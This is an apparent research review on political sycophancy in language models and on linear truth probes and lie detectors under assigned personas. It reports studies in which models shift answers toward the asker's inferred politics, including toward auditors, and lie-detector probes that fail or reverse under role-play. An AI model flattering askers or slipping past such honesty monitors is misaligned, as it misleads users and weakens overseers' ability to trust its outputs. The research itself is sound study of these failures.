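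Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, also varied the asker's stated politics, to question what political bias tests measure. They collected 30,990 responses from six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1. Most of the questions came from surveys by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, so they could compare each response with the answers of real Democrats and Republicans. On the 500 questions that divided the parties most, some prompts revealed nothing about the asker. Others began "As a progressive Democrat, I want your view on the following question", or the same with "conservative Republican". In a follow-up on the 30 most divisive questions, they also asked the models which answer the asker wanted to hear.

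| What the prompt reveals about the asker | Questions on which the model's answer was closer to Democrats' | Replies naming the Democratic answer as the one the asker wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70–77% | 75% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% | 87% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% | 19% |

The conservative cue lowered the share of Democratic-sounding answers by 28 to 62 percentage points, depending on the model. Measured by the average distance between a model's answers and each party's, the conservative cue moved answers to the right eight times as far as the progressive cue moved them to the left. Törnberg and Schimmel infer that the models already assume an anonymous asker wants a left-leaning answer. When they had the models describe that asker, 94% of the descriptions mentioned a researcher, pollster, academic or similar figure. If they are right, part of the left lean measured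 by bias tests is sycophancy toward the tester. Similarly, *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) found that when ChatGPT had no information about the user, its answers most resembled those it gave to left-leaning users.

The shift is large and appears in all six models. The explanation of the default lean is much less certain, because a simpler one also fits. The models may have a left lean of their own and adjust to users who say they are conservative. A model already near the left end of the scale has little room to move further left.

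At the midpoints of the ranges in the table, the progressive cue raised the Democratic share from about 74% to 89%, around 60% of the way to the maximum. The conservative cue lowered it from 74% to about 29%, around 60% of the way to zero. By this rough check, the two cues were about equally strong relative to the available room. The eightfold figure is also limited because each model gave only one answer per question in the main experiment. A single answer can't match the spread of opinion among real Democrats, so the distance from them could never fall to zero.

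Törnberg and Schimmel accept that a ceiling plays a part. But they argue that a model with a fixed ideology should resist a conservative cue, whereas the models that leaned furthest left by default moved furthest right when the asker was conservative (r = 0.80). This is weak evidence, partly because it comes from only six models. A model that starts further left also has to move further to reach the same conservative position, which produces some correlation by itself. And some models may give more clear-cut partisan answers than others under any prompt, which would make them look more Democratic by default and more Republican when a Republican asks.

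Other results in the same paper suggest that the lean is real. Törnberg and Schimmel tried three askers without obvious politics: an ordinary American, a student doing civics homework and a retiree with a survey that had come in the mail. If the default answers were flattery of a left-wing academic, the retiree should have received noticeably more conservative ones. But the retiree moved answers by only 0.03, compared with 0.47 for the conservative cue. The models also rated the anonymous asker 3.9 on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), almost exactly the centre. A model that leans left might also predict that any reasonable asker wants the answer it would give anyway, in which case the 75% partly reflects its own stance.

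POLI-SHIFT gives a further reason not to generalise from the asymmetry, because its results point the opposite way. Liberal wording and premises moved answers about three times as far from the answers to neutral survey questions as conservative wording and premises did, though the comparison is rough because the neutral questions weren't exact counterparts of the slanted ones. Overall, the evidence fits a moderate left lean combined with strong accommodation of people who state their politics. It is unclear how much of the lean would remain with a truly neutral asker, partly because nobody knows how to write a prompt that implies no asker.

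The cue is also slightly ambiguous, because a model could read "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" as a request to speak like one. Törnberg and Schimmel therefore tried a version in which the asker was a researcher at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. The same asymmetry appeared in a weaker form, so a misread instruction is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

### Identity and stated opinion

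A label such as "conservative Republican" describes the asker and also implies what she thinks. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, separated the two. They had 13 models comment on 450 short news items on subjects such as energy and welfare, each with evidence for both sides. Some prompts described the user as one of nine political types that Pew has identified among Americans. Some contained a first-person opinion with no hint of identity, and others contained both or neither. Three models, two of them among the 13, scored each comment from −10 (left) to +10 (right).

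Stated opinions and identity labels each shifted models' comments on their own, but often in different models. Llama 3.3 70B's comments differed by 10.3 points between right- and left-leaning opinions, but by only 4.6 points between identity labels. For Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, identity labels produced a gap of 15.8 points, while a stated opinion shifted its comments in the opposite direction. Kimi K2.5 would therefore appear robust in a sycophancy test that used only stated opinions. Across the 13 models, those that responded more strongly to one signal tended to respond less to the other (a rank correlation of −0.76).

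The user's described identity and expressed opinion together moved the models less than the sum of their separate effects. When the two conflicted, the models sometimes followed the identity. If the prompt described a user as a "Committed Conservative" and the user then expressed a left-leaning opinion, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B still moved almost seven points to the right. They were adapting to what such a person usually thinks rather than to what this user had just said. This adaptation uses the same information about groups that attributed-belief prompts test.

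The influence of identity may also be harder for the user to notice. In Fu and colleagues' study, the judges flagged comments for treating one position as the only defensible one in 18% of cases when the prompt revealed nothing, 30% when it gave an identity and 38% when it gave an opinion. The share of comments that left out one side's facts was 9%, 20% and 28% in the same three conditions.

Fu and colleagues invited some tailoring by telling the model that it was "providing an analysis for a user whose background is provided below". A person given the same brief would probably adapt too. They also put the identity in the system prompt and the opinion in the user's message, so placement could have affected the results, but they still found both effects after swapping the positions in two models. Their judges agreed only moderately with human raters on comments that followed both signals (r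 = 0.63), so the exact ranking of models is uncertain.

### The character the model plays

Telling a model who the user is differs from assigning it a persona. Fu and colleagues also gave five of their models a left-wing, centrist or right-wing persona. The choice of persona strongly affected a model's stance before the user had revealed anything. But having a persona barely affected how far a user could shift that stance, accounting for at most 1.3% of the variation in the size of the shift. Role-play and accommodation can evidently both affect the same answer, and a test that varies only one of them will miss the other.

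A persona's answers also depend on what the model takes that kind of person to be like. In *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models*, Antelmi, Galdeman and colleagues (2026) told six small open-weight models to act as a left-leaning, right-leaning or typical social media user. The models then rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to endorse real tweets about the war in Ukraine. On tweets without persuasion techniques, the left and right personas both averaged about 3.4. On tweets with slogans, name-calling, loaded language or appeals to fear, the right persona still averaged 3.4, but the left persona fell to 2.4. The experiment had no human comparison group, so these ratings may reflect a stereotype of right-leaning people. They also don't show whether the models considered the tweets true.

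Reading a persona's answers is a poor way to tell whether its stance matches the model's default. Kabir and colleagues asked GPT-4o to judge whether the author of a political answer was a genuine partisan or a pretender. GPT-4o identified the answers as pretence in only 9% of cases when left-leaning models played a right-wing persona, and in 12% when right-leaning models played a left-wing one.

Kabir and colleagues designed a challenge test that adds an argument to each economic statement. They ran it with no persona, with a left-wing one and with a right-wing one. They counted a topic as consistent if the model held firm in at least one of these settings and never held firm on opposite sides, even if it gave way in the other two. The headline figures of 58% to 95% consistency in left-leaning models therefore don't measure how often those models kept their stance when challenged. With no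 persona, left-leaning models changed their stance under argument in about 52% of cases and right-leaning ones in about 42%.

The test is more useful for predicting which stances will give way. The researchers sampled each answer several times, grouped the results into clusters C with the same meaning, and calculated the semantic entropy:

entropy = −Σ P(C) log P(C).

The entropy of a model's answers is zero when they all mean the same thing and grows as their meanings vary. When a stance that changed under argument was compared with one that didn't, the stance that changed had the higher entropy up to 78% of the time. Models are thus easier to argue out of answers that they already give inconsistently. If the same is true of factual questions, a change of framing should affect answers about half-learned facts more than answers about well-known ones.

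### How closely partisan personas resemble partisan people

Psychologists call it "motivated reasoning" when people process information in a way that leads to the conclusion they want. A committed Republican, for example, might examine a study less critically if it supports her party's energy policy than if it undermines it. In 2025 Saloni Dash and colleagues argued that models with assigned personas behave similarly, including when those with political personas judge scientific evidence. If so, a persona could change how a model uses facts as well as which side it speaks for.

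In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Pate, He and colleagues (2026) reran four experiments on American political opinion with ten models, mostly without personas, to see how closely the models resemble people. In one of the original experiments, about a 2007 energy law, telling some participants that they would later have to justify their party affiliation made them follow their party more closely. Another tested whether politicized claims about fracking reduced people's support for it, and whether warnings and corrections restored that support.

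Pate and colleagues gave the models the same texts and compared the pattern of their average answers across conditions with the human pattern. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. The highest value was 0.53, for GPT-4o mini on the energy law, and most were much lower. The models' support for a policy was also less closely related to their ratings of the arguments for and against it than people's support was. In the two experiments that asked for both, the tau between support and ratings was 0.79 and 0.90 for people, and 0.67 and 0.66 for o3-mini, the best model across the two.

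These results are patchy because only three of the ten models answered often enough to be included in all four experiments. The lack of party loyalty is also unsurprising, since the models had no party. In a test more relevant to personas, Pate and colleagues gave some of the models demographic descriptions matching the participants in the fracking experiment, and they still didn't reproduce the human pattern. This single experiment doesn't refute the findings of Dash and colleagues, who used different tasks.

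A model assigned a partisan persona may therefore give the answers a partisan would give without arriving at them in the same way. A person who reasons her way to rejecting the evidence on global warming has changed her belief, but a model playing her may reach the same conclusion while retaining what it knows about the climate, which it can use again as soon as the role ends.

### Do facts move less than opinions?

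*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) makes the best direct comparison of settled and contested questions, testing both in the same experiment. In each of 7,500 conversations, a scripted user revealed a view over seven messages, asked a question and then pressed twice for a direct answer. The topics were abortion, Catalan independence, climate change, the moral status of Nazism and, as a control, pineapple on pizza. Two models scored the answers of six AI systems from 0 to 10. They counted refusals separately, because a list of arguments for both sides is not a moderate opinion.

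The table shows how often each system refused to take a position on abortion and how far its answers shifted toward the user's view from one end of the range of users to the other. The shift is calculated from Timoneda's estimates.

| System | Refused on abortion | Movement on abortion (points) | Movement on pizza (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 3.2 | 5.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | 1.2 | 3.8 |
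| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 2.9 | 8.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 6.1 | 6.7 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | none given | 7.6 |

For every system except GPT-5.5, the abortion figures are based on a small minority of answers. Refusals also varied with the user. Claude took a position in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users and in about 3% of its answers to everyone else. On climate change and Nazism, five of the six systems kept the same position for every user. Grok accommodated climate sceptics the most.

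So a model's answers shift less on facts than on opinions, at least when the fact is as well established as human-caused warming and only the asker's views change. But the experiment includes only one politicized fact, climate change, and developers have probably paid more attention to it than to any other. The top of the climate scale also stood for the view that warming is both human-caused and serious, which adds a judgement to the fact.

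Answers may also stay steady for reasons other than knowledge. Most systems held firm in condemning Nazism, which is a moral judgement. Timoneda suggests that a firm answer carries little risk for a developer where nearly everyone agrees, while any clear answer on abortion can look partisan. A developer could train a model to hold firm on either kind of question, whatever information it had. The pizza results support the idea that training accounts for much of the difference. Every system readily adapted to the user's taste in toppings, so those that held back on abortion could have accommodated the user there too.

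Models may answer less consistently on less famous facts. In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) tested models on yes/no questions about politically charged subjects, all with factual answers that shouldn't depend on the user. They placed one of 8,011 real conversations between a person and a chatbot before each question, without describing the user, and measured the probability that the model would answer "yes". Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B were more likely to give older people answers that fit a conservative worldview and younger people answers that fit a liberal one. The answers also varied with the user's gender and ethnicity, more so in Qwen3 than in Llama 3.

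This is direct evidence that answers to factual questions can depend on the asker, even without a stated identity, but it is hard to tell by how much. Kearney and colleagues tested whether the answers were consistent and didn't score whether they were correct. They counted a question as sensitive if the difference between groups was statistically significant. With thousands of conversations, a difference can pass that test and still be too small to turn a yes into a no. About one question in 20 would also pass by chance. Real conversations differ in subject as well as style, so some of the older users may already have expressed conservative opinions, and the model could have been responding to those opinions rather than to how they wrote.

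Assigned personas can also affect a model's factual accuracy, even on questions with no political content. *Bias Runs Deep* (2023) tested ChatGPT-3.5 under 19 personas, some defined by political affiliation, on 24 sets of questions in knowledge, reasoning and programming. Its scores fell under many of the personas. ChatGPT-3.5 is very old, and later models may be able to adopt a persona's opinions without performing worse. Still, mistakes made under a persona don't necessarily show gaps in the model's knowledge, since ChatGPT-3.5 did better without the persona.

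None of these experiments applied the same cue to both a broad range of politicized facts and a matching set of opinions. Such a test would need obscure facts as well as famous ones, because Kabir and colleagues' work on uncertainty gives some reason to expect a model's answers to change more on the obscure ones. It would also need facts that are inconvenient for each side. If every correct answer favoured progressives, a left-leaning model would look as steady as a well-informed one.

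An experiment that changes the asker would have to examine more than yes-or-no answers. The *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election Season* (2025) compared answers about healthcare given with different information about the user's identity. The content was similar, but the order, emphasis and wording changed, so that Republican priorities appeared as "market-based solutions" in one answer and "lowering costs" in another. A yes/no test would likewise record no shift if a progressive and a conservative asked about global warming and both learned that human activity is the main cause, but one answer started with the evidence and the other with the remaining uncertainties.

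## Probes for truth under an assigned persona

A model playing a climate sceptic may deny that people cause global warming while still holding the correct information. To check this, a researcher can record the model's activations while it plays the part and test whether a truth probe still classifies the denied fact as true.

### Building a truth probe

Many studies train truth probes on the settled statements from Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark's *The Geometry of Truth*. These include sentences like "The city of Paris is in France", versions that name the wrong country, and right and wrong translations from Spanish. The researcher also has to choose the layer and the position at which to record the activations h. The usual position is the last token (the last word fragment or punctuation mark), because by then the model has processed the whole sentence.

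The probe computes a raw score s = w·h + b for each statement and turns it into the probability p from the earlier formula. Logistic regression, the usual way to fit the probe, adjusts w and b to minimise

−Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)],

where y is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. A confident mistake adds a lot to this sum, and a hesitant one adds little.

A probe's high accuracy on its training statements is almost no evidence that it detects truth. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a probe for Llama 3.1 8B on 1,116 statements about cities. The model computes 4,096 activations per layer. When activations outnumber statements, some set of weights will nearly always separate the statements labelled true from those labelled false, even if the labels are random. Researchers therefore penalise large weights and, more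 importantly, test the probe on new topics.

Sturgeon and colleagues trained probes on three of four datasets at a time and tested them on the fourth. A common measure of a probe's performance is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a probe that scores every false statement above every true one gets 0. At one layer of Llama 3.3 70B, their probes had an average AUC of 0.85 on the held-out datasets.

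Raw scores from different contexts aren't comparable, because chat formatting alone can shift all of them. Sturgeon and colleagues therefore calibrate each score using the average for false statements, m_F, and the average for true ones, m_T:

z = (s − m_F) / (m_T − m_F).

A typical falsehood now scores 0 and a typical truth scores 1. A statement's "lift" is its z after the researchers change the model minus its z before the change.

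Suppose, with invented numbers, that false statements average −4 in the original model and true ones average 6. A statement about the aether, which nineteenth-century physicists thought carried light, scores −2, so its calibrated score is z = (−2 + 4) / 10 = 0.2. After the model is trained to play Charles Darwin, false statements average −2, true ones average 8, and the aether statement scores 1, which gives z = (1 + 2) / 10 = 0.3. The statement's raw score rose by 3 points, but both averages rose by 2, so the lift is only 0.1, or a tenth of the distance between the average false statement and the average true one.

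### Searching for truth without labels

Labels record what researchers take to be true, which may differ from what the model holds to be true. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Collin Burns and colleagues tried to do without them. Their method, contrast-consistent search, turns a question such as "Are cats mammals?" into two texts, x⁺ ending in "Yes" and x⁻ ending in "No". After removing the average difference between "Yes" texts and "No" texts, they trained a probe to minimise

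[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}².

The left-hand term is smallest when the probabilities of an answer and its opposite add up to one, as they should if beliefs are consistent. The right-hand term keeps the probe from meeting this condition by assigning 0.5 to everything.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that properties other than truth can also satisfy the consistency condition. A probe can track any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters, by outputting p(x⁺) = 1 and p(x⁻) = 0 when the property is present and the reverse when it is absent. This makes both terms of the loss zero, the best possible score, even though the probe ignores the question's correct answer.

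They also showed that the problem occurs in practice. They gave Chinchilla 70B film reviews and added, at random, that Alice thought the review was positive or negative. Probes trained without labels then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the reviewer's. In a subtler version, Alice sorted short texts by topic and was correct except on texts about companies, which she always mislabelled because she disliked capitalism. Nearly half of the contrast-consistent probes, which differed only in their random starting values, gave Alice's wrong answer on new texts about companies. Other methods that used no labels mostly stayed accurate.

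Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the film-review probes may have detected only whether two words matched, and not Alice's beliefs. Their broader objection still holds. Representing what different political groups believe would probably help a model predict internet text, and a party's beliefs can be as consistent as the truth. A search for consistency could therefore find the Republican or Democratic view of a politicized fact. Logistic regression with labels worked well in all of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, and the later studies of personas rely on it.

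### Playing historical characters

Sturgeon and colleagues used labelled probes on models playing 15 personas from the past. Ten were historical figures, including Darwin, Marie Curie and Richard Nixon, and five were general types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each persona, they generated 120 false statements that the person would have accepted ("era-believed") and 120 false statements on similar topics that the person would have rejected ("era-false"). A probe that tracks only truth should score the two sets alike.

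They changed the models in five ways:

- A system prompt described the character, the period and the limits of the character's knowledge.
- Up to 32 questions and answers supplied biographical facts in the first person without naming the character.
- Fine-tuning, meaning further training, used 300 examples of the character's replies.
- Open Character Training, a more thorough method, taught the model to prefer replies that fitted a written description of the character's worldview, and then trained it on self-descriptions in character.
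- Training on bad medical advice produced emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on harmful material makes a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects.

They then scored the falsehoods with the probes. In separate conversations, they had the model assert a falsehood, then either challenged it ("Are you sure? Many experts disagree.") or asked a question whose answer depended on the falsehood. The table gives results for Llama 3.3 70B.

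| Training | Lift of false statements | Defended the falsehood when challenged | Reasoned from the falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The fine-tuned models adopted their roles, identifying themselves as the character in 98% of replies. They rarely defended the character's errors but defended true statements from the same era 65% of the time, so they weren't just giving in out of habit. A model can apparently speak as Darwin without coming to treat his mistakes as facts.

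The contrast with emergent misalignment is less clear than 0.05 against 0.28 suggests, because the two numbers describe different statements. The 0.28 covers only denials of historical atrocities and praise for the people responsible, such as the statement that Hitler was a visionary leader. That statement is partly a value judgement, so it is hard to label true or false. The average lift across all 13 categories of statement that Sturgeon and colleagues tested was about 0.11. For conspiracy theories, a category that includes the claim that climate change is a hoax, the lift was 0.16 in Llama but only 0.02 in the much smaller Qwen 3 8B.

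Results were also mixed when the amount of training was equal. With about 7,000 examples, training Llama to play the mathematician Ada Lovelace produced a lift of 0.17, against 0.44 for emergent misalignment. With 4,000 examples on Qwen, the character training had the larger lift, 0.07 against 0.03. In every comparison, the misaligned models defended their falsehoods far more often than the character-trained models did. But they also defended false claims about ordinary facts, so the challenge partly measured general stubbornness.

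### The protection gap

Sturgeon and colleagues summarise their results by calling role-play shallow. One of their own measurements complicates this. They compared how much the raw scores of era-believed and era-false statements changed when the model took on a persona:

protection gap = Δ(era-believed) − Δ(era-false).

The gap at layer 56 of Llama was 0.86 with a system prompt and 0.93 after fine-tuning, and it was positive for all 15 personas in both cases. A truth probe evidently responds to what the character would have believed.

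Nearly all statements moved away from the truth, and the gap was positive because the character's errors moved the least. With a system prompt, at layer 30, these era-believed statements fell by 0.91 points, while era-false ones fell by 1.88. Statements that were true and accepted at the time fell by 1.61, so the distance between them and the character's errors shrank by 0.70. Simple facts that hold in every era fell by 2.38, but it would be odd to conclude that the model had begun to doubt them.

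These are raw scores, and the gap looks much smaller after calibration. For the fine-tuned models, the calibrated gap was 0.08 at layer 30 and −0.03, or practically zero, at layer 56, where the probe was retrained on each fine-tuned model. The layer 30 figures deserve less weight because the probe's accuracy on chat-formatted statements fell to chance between layers 24 and 30, while its AUC at layer 56 was 0.92.

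It is also unclear how much of the gap depends on the particular character. In Llama, 32 biographical facts about that character produced a gap of 0.88 at layer 30, and facts mixed from the other 14 personas produced a gap of 0.67. Most of the effect in Llama therefore seems to come from talking like almost any historical figure, although in Qwen only the matching biography produced a positive gap.

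The model also represents the character's opinions largely separately from truth. Sturgeon and colleagues trained another probe to distinguish era-believed from era-false statements. It was 95% accurate, and its direction was almost exactly at right angles to the truth direction. One would expect this of a model that can answer attributed-belief prompts about Darwin without agreeing with him.

Role-play left a faint trace on the truth scores but didn't reverse them. More thorough training can change them more. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-32B on invented news articles, research papers and policy briefs about why people use AI assistants. One copy's documents said that users mostly wanted to help others, and another's said that users mostly wanted to exploit them. In each copy, a truth direction fitted on the original model, using only statements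 about cities and translations, scored the account that copy was trained on higher than the competing accounts. The result held when the claims were negated.

The original model had much less reason to hold a firm view about the motives of AI users than about whether Paris is in France, so these claims may have been easy to plant. Still, the result fits Slocum and colleagues' finding that training on invented documents can plant false claims deeply. If a developer trained a model on partisan accounts of an election in the same way, a probe might well score those accounts as true, which would correctly reflect the model's slanted belief without showing whether the accounts were accurate.

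### A conversation that reverses the scores

Lampinen and colleagues found a much larger change. They worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B and used yes-or-no questions. Instead of a statement's last token, they recorded the activations at the answer itself, once for "Yes" and once for "No". If φ(q, a) is the probe's raw score for answer a to question q, with a⁺ the correct answer and a⁻ the incorrect one, then

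margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)].

The margin is positive when the probe scores the correct answer higher than the incorrect one, and negative when it ranks them in reverse. Anything that shifts both scores equally does not change the margin.

They first told the model that today was "opposite day" and that it should answer every question with the opposite of the truth. After two example questions, a probe trained on ordinary questions scored the false answers as factual. The model presumably still had its knowledge of basic science, so the probe had probably learned to recognise the answer the model was supposed to give, which in ordinary training examples is also the true one.

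They therefore retrained the probe on questions both with and without the opposite-day prompt, always labelling answers by their truth, so that it could no longer succeed by detecting the expected answer. They then replayed two conversations, one in which a model discusses its own consciousness and another in which it endorses the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. In both, the margin turned negative on questions related to the conversation but stayed positive on general science questions.

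The model's own answers changed in the same way. It answered 78% of the chakra questions correctly before the conversation and none afterwards, while its accuracy on general facts fell only from 99% to 95%. So a probe that still works on general facts during a conversation may fail on the subject under discussion.

Several variations suggest that role-play caused the changes. When two models argued about whether they were conscious, the scores moved back and forth as Gemma switched sides. In the chakra conversation, the scores moved much of the way back after the user asked Gemma to review its replies and it criticised them. Stories that the model had apparently written at a user's request changed the scores far less, although their content was equally strange. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the scores reflect the role the model is playing at that moment, not a lasting change in what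 it knows.

If that is right, they agree with Sturgeon and colleagues that the model keeps the information while playing a role. But their results differ on probes, because the margin shows that a probe can fail to detect it.

### Why one role moves the scores and another reverses them

The two studies differ in too many ways for a simple comparison, but some explanations are more plausible than others.

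One difference is which token's activations each study used. Sturgeon and colleagues placed each statement in the user's message and took the activations at its end, so the model was processing something another person had said. Lampinen and colleagues took them at an answer in the model's own turn, where truth is easily confused with whether the answer suits the character. This difference probably matters, but it can't be the full explanation, because Sturgeon and colleagues repeated their scoring with the statements in the model's turn and got much the same results.

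The length of the conversation is a less likely explanation. Long stories had little effect, and in the staged argument one message was enough to change the scores. Whether the model has already spoken in character seems to matter more. A system prompt assigns a role, but a replayed conversation also contains the model's earlier claims, which it would have to contradict to answer truthfully.

The topics also differ. Before any conversation, Gemma correctly answered 99% of general questions but only 86% of those about consciousness, so its knowledge of consciousness was less firm to begin with. The answer to a question like "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences) also depends on who "you" is. If the model is playing a conscious machine, "yes" is true of the character. The truth of a statement about the aether or the cause of global warming doesn't depend on who makes it. The consciousness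 results may therefore exaggerate how easily a role could reverse the scores for a politicized fact.

Differences between the models are hard to assess because neither team ran its test on the other's main model. Within the Gemma family, the reversal was weaker at 12 billion parameters and mostly absent at 4 billion, which suggests that larger models change more. But Llama 3.3 70B, which is larger than any of the Gemma models, showed no reversal in the other study.

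The probe's training data may matter more than any of these. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) compared probes on the same models and answers. They had three models play 15 characters who reject established facts, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a conspiracy theorist. Unlike Sturgeon and colleagues, they scored statements that the models had produced themselves. They kept only questions that the default assistant answered correctly, which showed that the models had the information.

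In one test, the true answer came from the default assistant and the false one from the character, each with its own system prompt, so a probe could do well by detecting which prompt was present. In a harder test, the researchers placed both answers after the character's prompt. They also built a compliance test, in which a model might be asked to add 7 and 6 and put the result in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", broke the formatting rule, and the false one, "[11]", followed it. The table shows the AUC for some of the probes on Llama 3.3 70B.

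| What the probe learned from | Separate prompts | Character's prompt for both | Compliance test |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in plain text | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.07 |
| The same statements in chat format | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| The follow-up question "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Statements plus orders to answer falsely | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

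Two probes that performed well when the prompts differed ranked answers worse than chance when the prompt was the same. On the compliance test, nearly all the older probes reversed truthful and untruthful answers. They had learned to detect something like obedience, because a model that follows its usual training is both obedient and truthful.

The last row is von Klinski and colleagues' own probe. Its training data included questions that the model was instructed to answer incorrectly, with both possible answers labelled true or false, so success on the compliance test was almost guaranteed. The training data included no characters, so the result on characters was not guaranteed in the same way. That result is the best evidence so far that a linear probe can recover a known fact while the model denies it in character.

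This makes the reversal in Gemma more puzzling, because the opposite-day training used much the same idea. The two studies still differ in conversation length, topics and the exact position of the reading. Von Klinski and colleagues tested only single exchanges and leave long conversations to later work. An obvious next step would be to apply their probe to the chakra conversation.

### What a probe can miss or mistake

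Even without a persona, a probe can track a property other than truth. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2024), found that earlier truth classifiers failed on statements negated with "not". Poulis and colleagues traced this problem through the layers of Llama 3.1 8B. From layer 4, a probe trained on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" classified new sentences of that kind almost perfectly. But between layers 4 and 10 it got almost all the negated versions wrong, scoring "The city of Paris is not in Australia" as false. The same probe handled both kinds only in the middle layers. A researcher who tested only positive sentences at an early layer would have reported a nearly perfect truth probe.

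The instruction in a prompt can also change how well a probe works. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before a statement, the truth direction for simple facts became almost perpendicular to the one they had found without the question, and the AUC of the original probes dropped sharply at some layers. This is a problem for researchers who study framing manipulations, because they would want to hold the probe fixed while they change the prompt.

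Probes also do badly when the truth takes several steps to work out. Poulis and colleagues tested probes on statements about whether exactly two of five listed cities were in Germany. Probes trained on single facts did poorly, and even one trained on counting over two cities reached an AUC of only 0.57, little better than chance. A probe trained directly on the five-city statements reached 0.82, so the information was present but the other probes missed it. Claims like "unemployment fell faster under this president than under the last one" require comparable steps, so a low score for such a claim, if true, would be weak evidence that the model didn't know it.

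All of these probes also have to score a statement as closer to true or closer to false. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, object that a model's information may support neither a claim nor its negation, as with contested or underspecified claims. A probability near 0.5 doesn't reliably identify these cases, since it could mean that the model lacks the information, that the claim is ambiguous, or that the probe doesn't work on this subject. They also question using correct answers as labels for what a model knows. If the model is wrong about some of the statements used to train the probe, the probe learns partly from labels that contradict the model's own view.

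Most of these readings also don't show that the model uses the truth direction when it answers. Lampinen and colleagues did steer Gemma, using a separate direction that they took from the token just before the answer. Steering pushed the model toward "yes" on the chakra questions in an empty conversation, but toward "no" after the chakra conversation.

### Truth probes on politicized claims

Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) come closest to a test on politicized claims in *Persona Perspectives*. They trained probes on uncontroversial statements from Wikipedia, using models with no system prompt. They then applied the probes to 360 statements on 12 controversial topics, including climate change, COVID-19 and election integrity. Half were statements they expected liberals to endorse, and half were conservative counterparts. The system prompt was a single sentence, either "Respond as an American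 liberal Democrat" or the equivalent for a conservative Republican.

The scores shifted toward the persona's views. When Llama 3.1 8B had no persona, a linear probe gave the typical liberal statement an 86% probability of being true. This rose to 98% with the liberal persona and fell below 50% with the conservative persona. Two other kinds of classifier, including one built from the model's representations of words such as "accurate" and "mistaken", also put it below 50% with the conservative persona. Accuracy on ordinary facts mostly stayed high, as it had in the chakra conversation.

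This effect is far bigger than the one a system prompt had on era-believed falsehoods, possibly because of where the activations were read. Kozlowski and colleagues took them at the last token before the model's reply, so their probes could have learned to detect whether the model was about to agree with a statement. On ordinary facts, this would look the same as detecting truth, since a model playing a conservative Republican still agrees that Paris is the capital of France. Even under the conservative persona, the probes scored many conservative statements as untrue, and the model rarely denied the reality of climate change. This result would be expected whether the probes detected truth or the model's coming answer.

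The experiment can't distinguish between them because its statements have no truth labels. GPT-5-mini guessed which side would endorse each statement, but a statement that liberals endorse may be false. So the study shows that a truth probe's score depends on the assigned politics, but not whether the score was right before the persona was assigned or became wrong afterwards.

None of these studies has validated a truth probe on politicized facts. Researchers could start with the harder test by von Klinski and colleagues, placing the true and the false answer to the same political question after the same partisan prompt and checking whether the probe ranks the true one higher. As in tests that change the asker, the set would need facts that are inconvenient for each side. It should also include facts that experts get right and the public gets wrong, as well as cases where a well-known expert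 consensus later proved mistaken, to separate truth from acceptance by scientists. The set would also need negated versions of the statements, and the probe would have to pass at the end of a long conversation as well as after a one-line prompt.

Researchers would still have to establish, without relying on the probe, that the model knows a fact before they could count a wrong score as the probe's error. Von Klinski and colleagues did this by discarding every question that the default assistant got wrong. This filter works for role-play, but it would also discard cases where a developer has trained the default assistant itself to deny a political fact.

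## Probes for political leaning and for the model's own position

A truth probe has nothing to detect on whether a government should tax carbon, because neither answer is true. Researchers can still train a probe on political labels, such as the party of the person who wrote a text, but it is hard to tell whose politics the probe detects.

Suppose a conservative user pastes in a progressive senator's speech for a carbon tax and asks the model what to make of it. The text leans left, the user leans right, and the model may favour the tax, oppose it or have no settled position. These three are rarely separable in ordinary training data. Republicans mostly post Republican opinions, so a probe trained on their messages could learn to detect either the opinions or the writer's party and would score equally well either way.

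### The politics of a text

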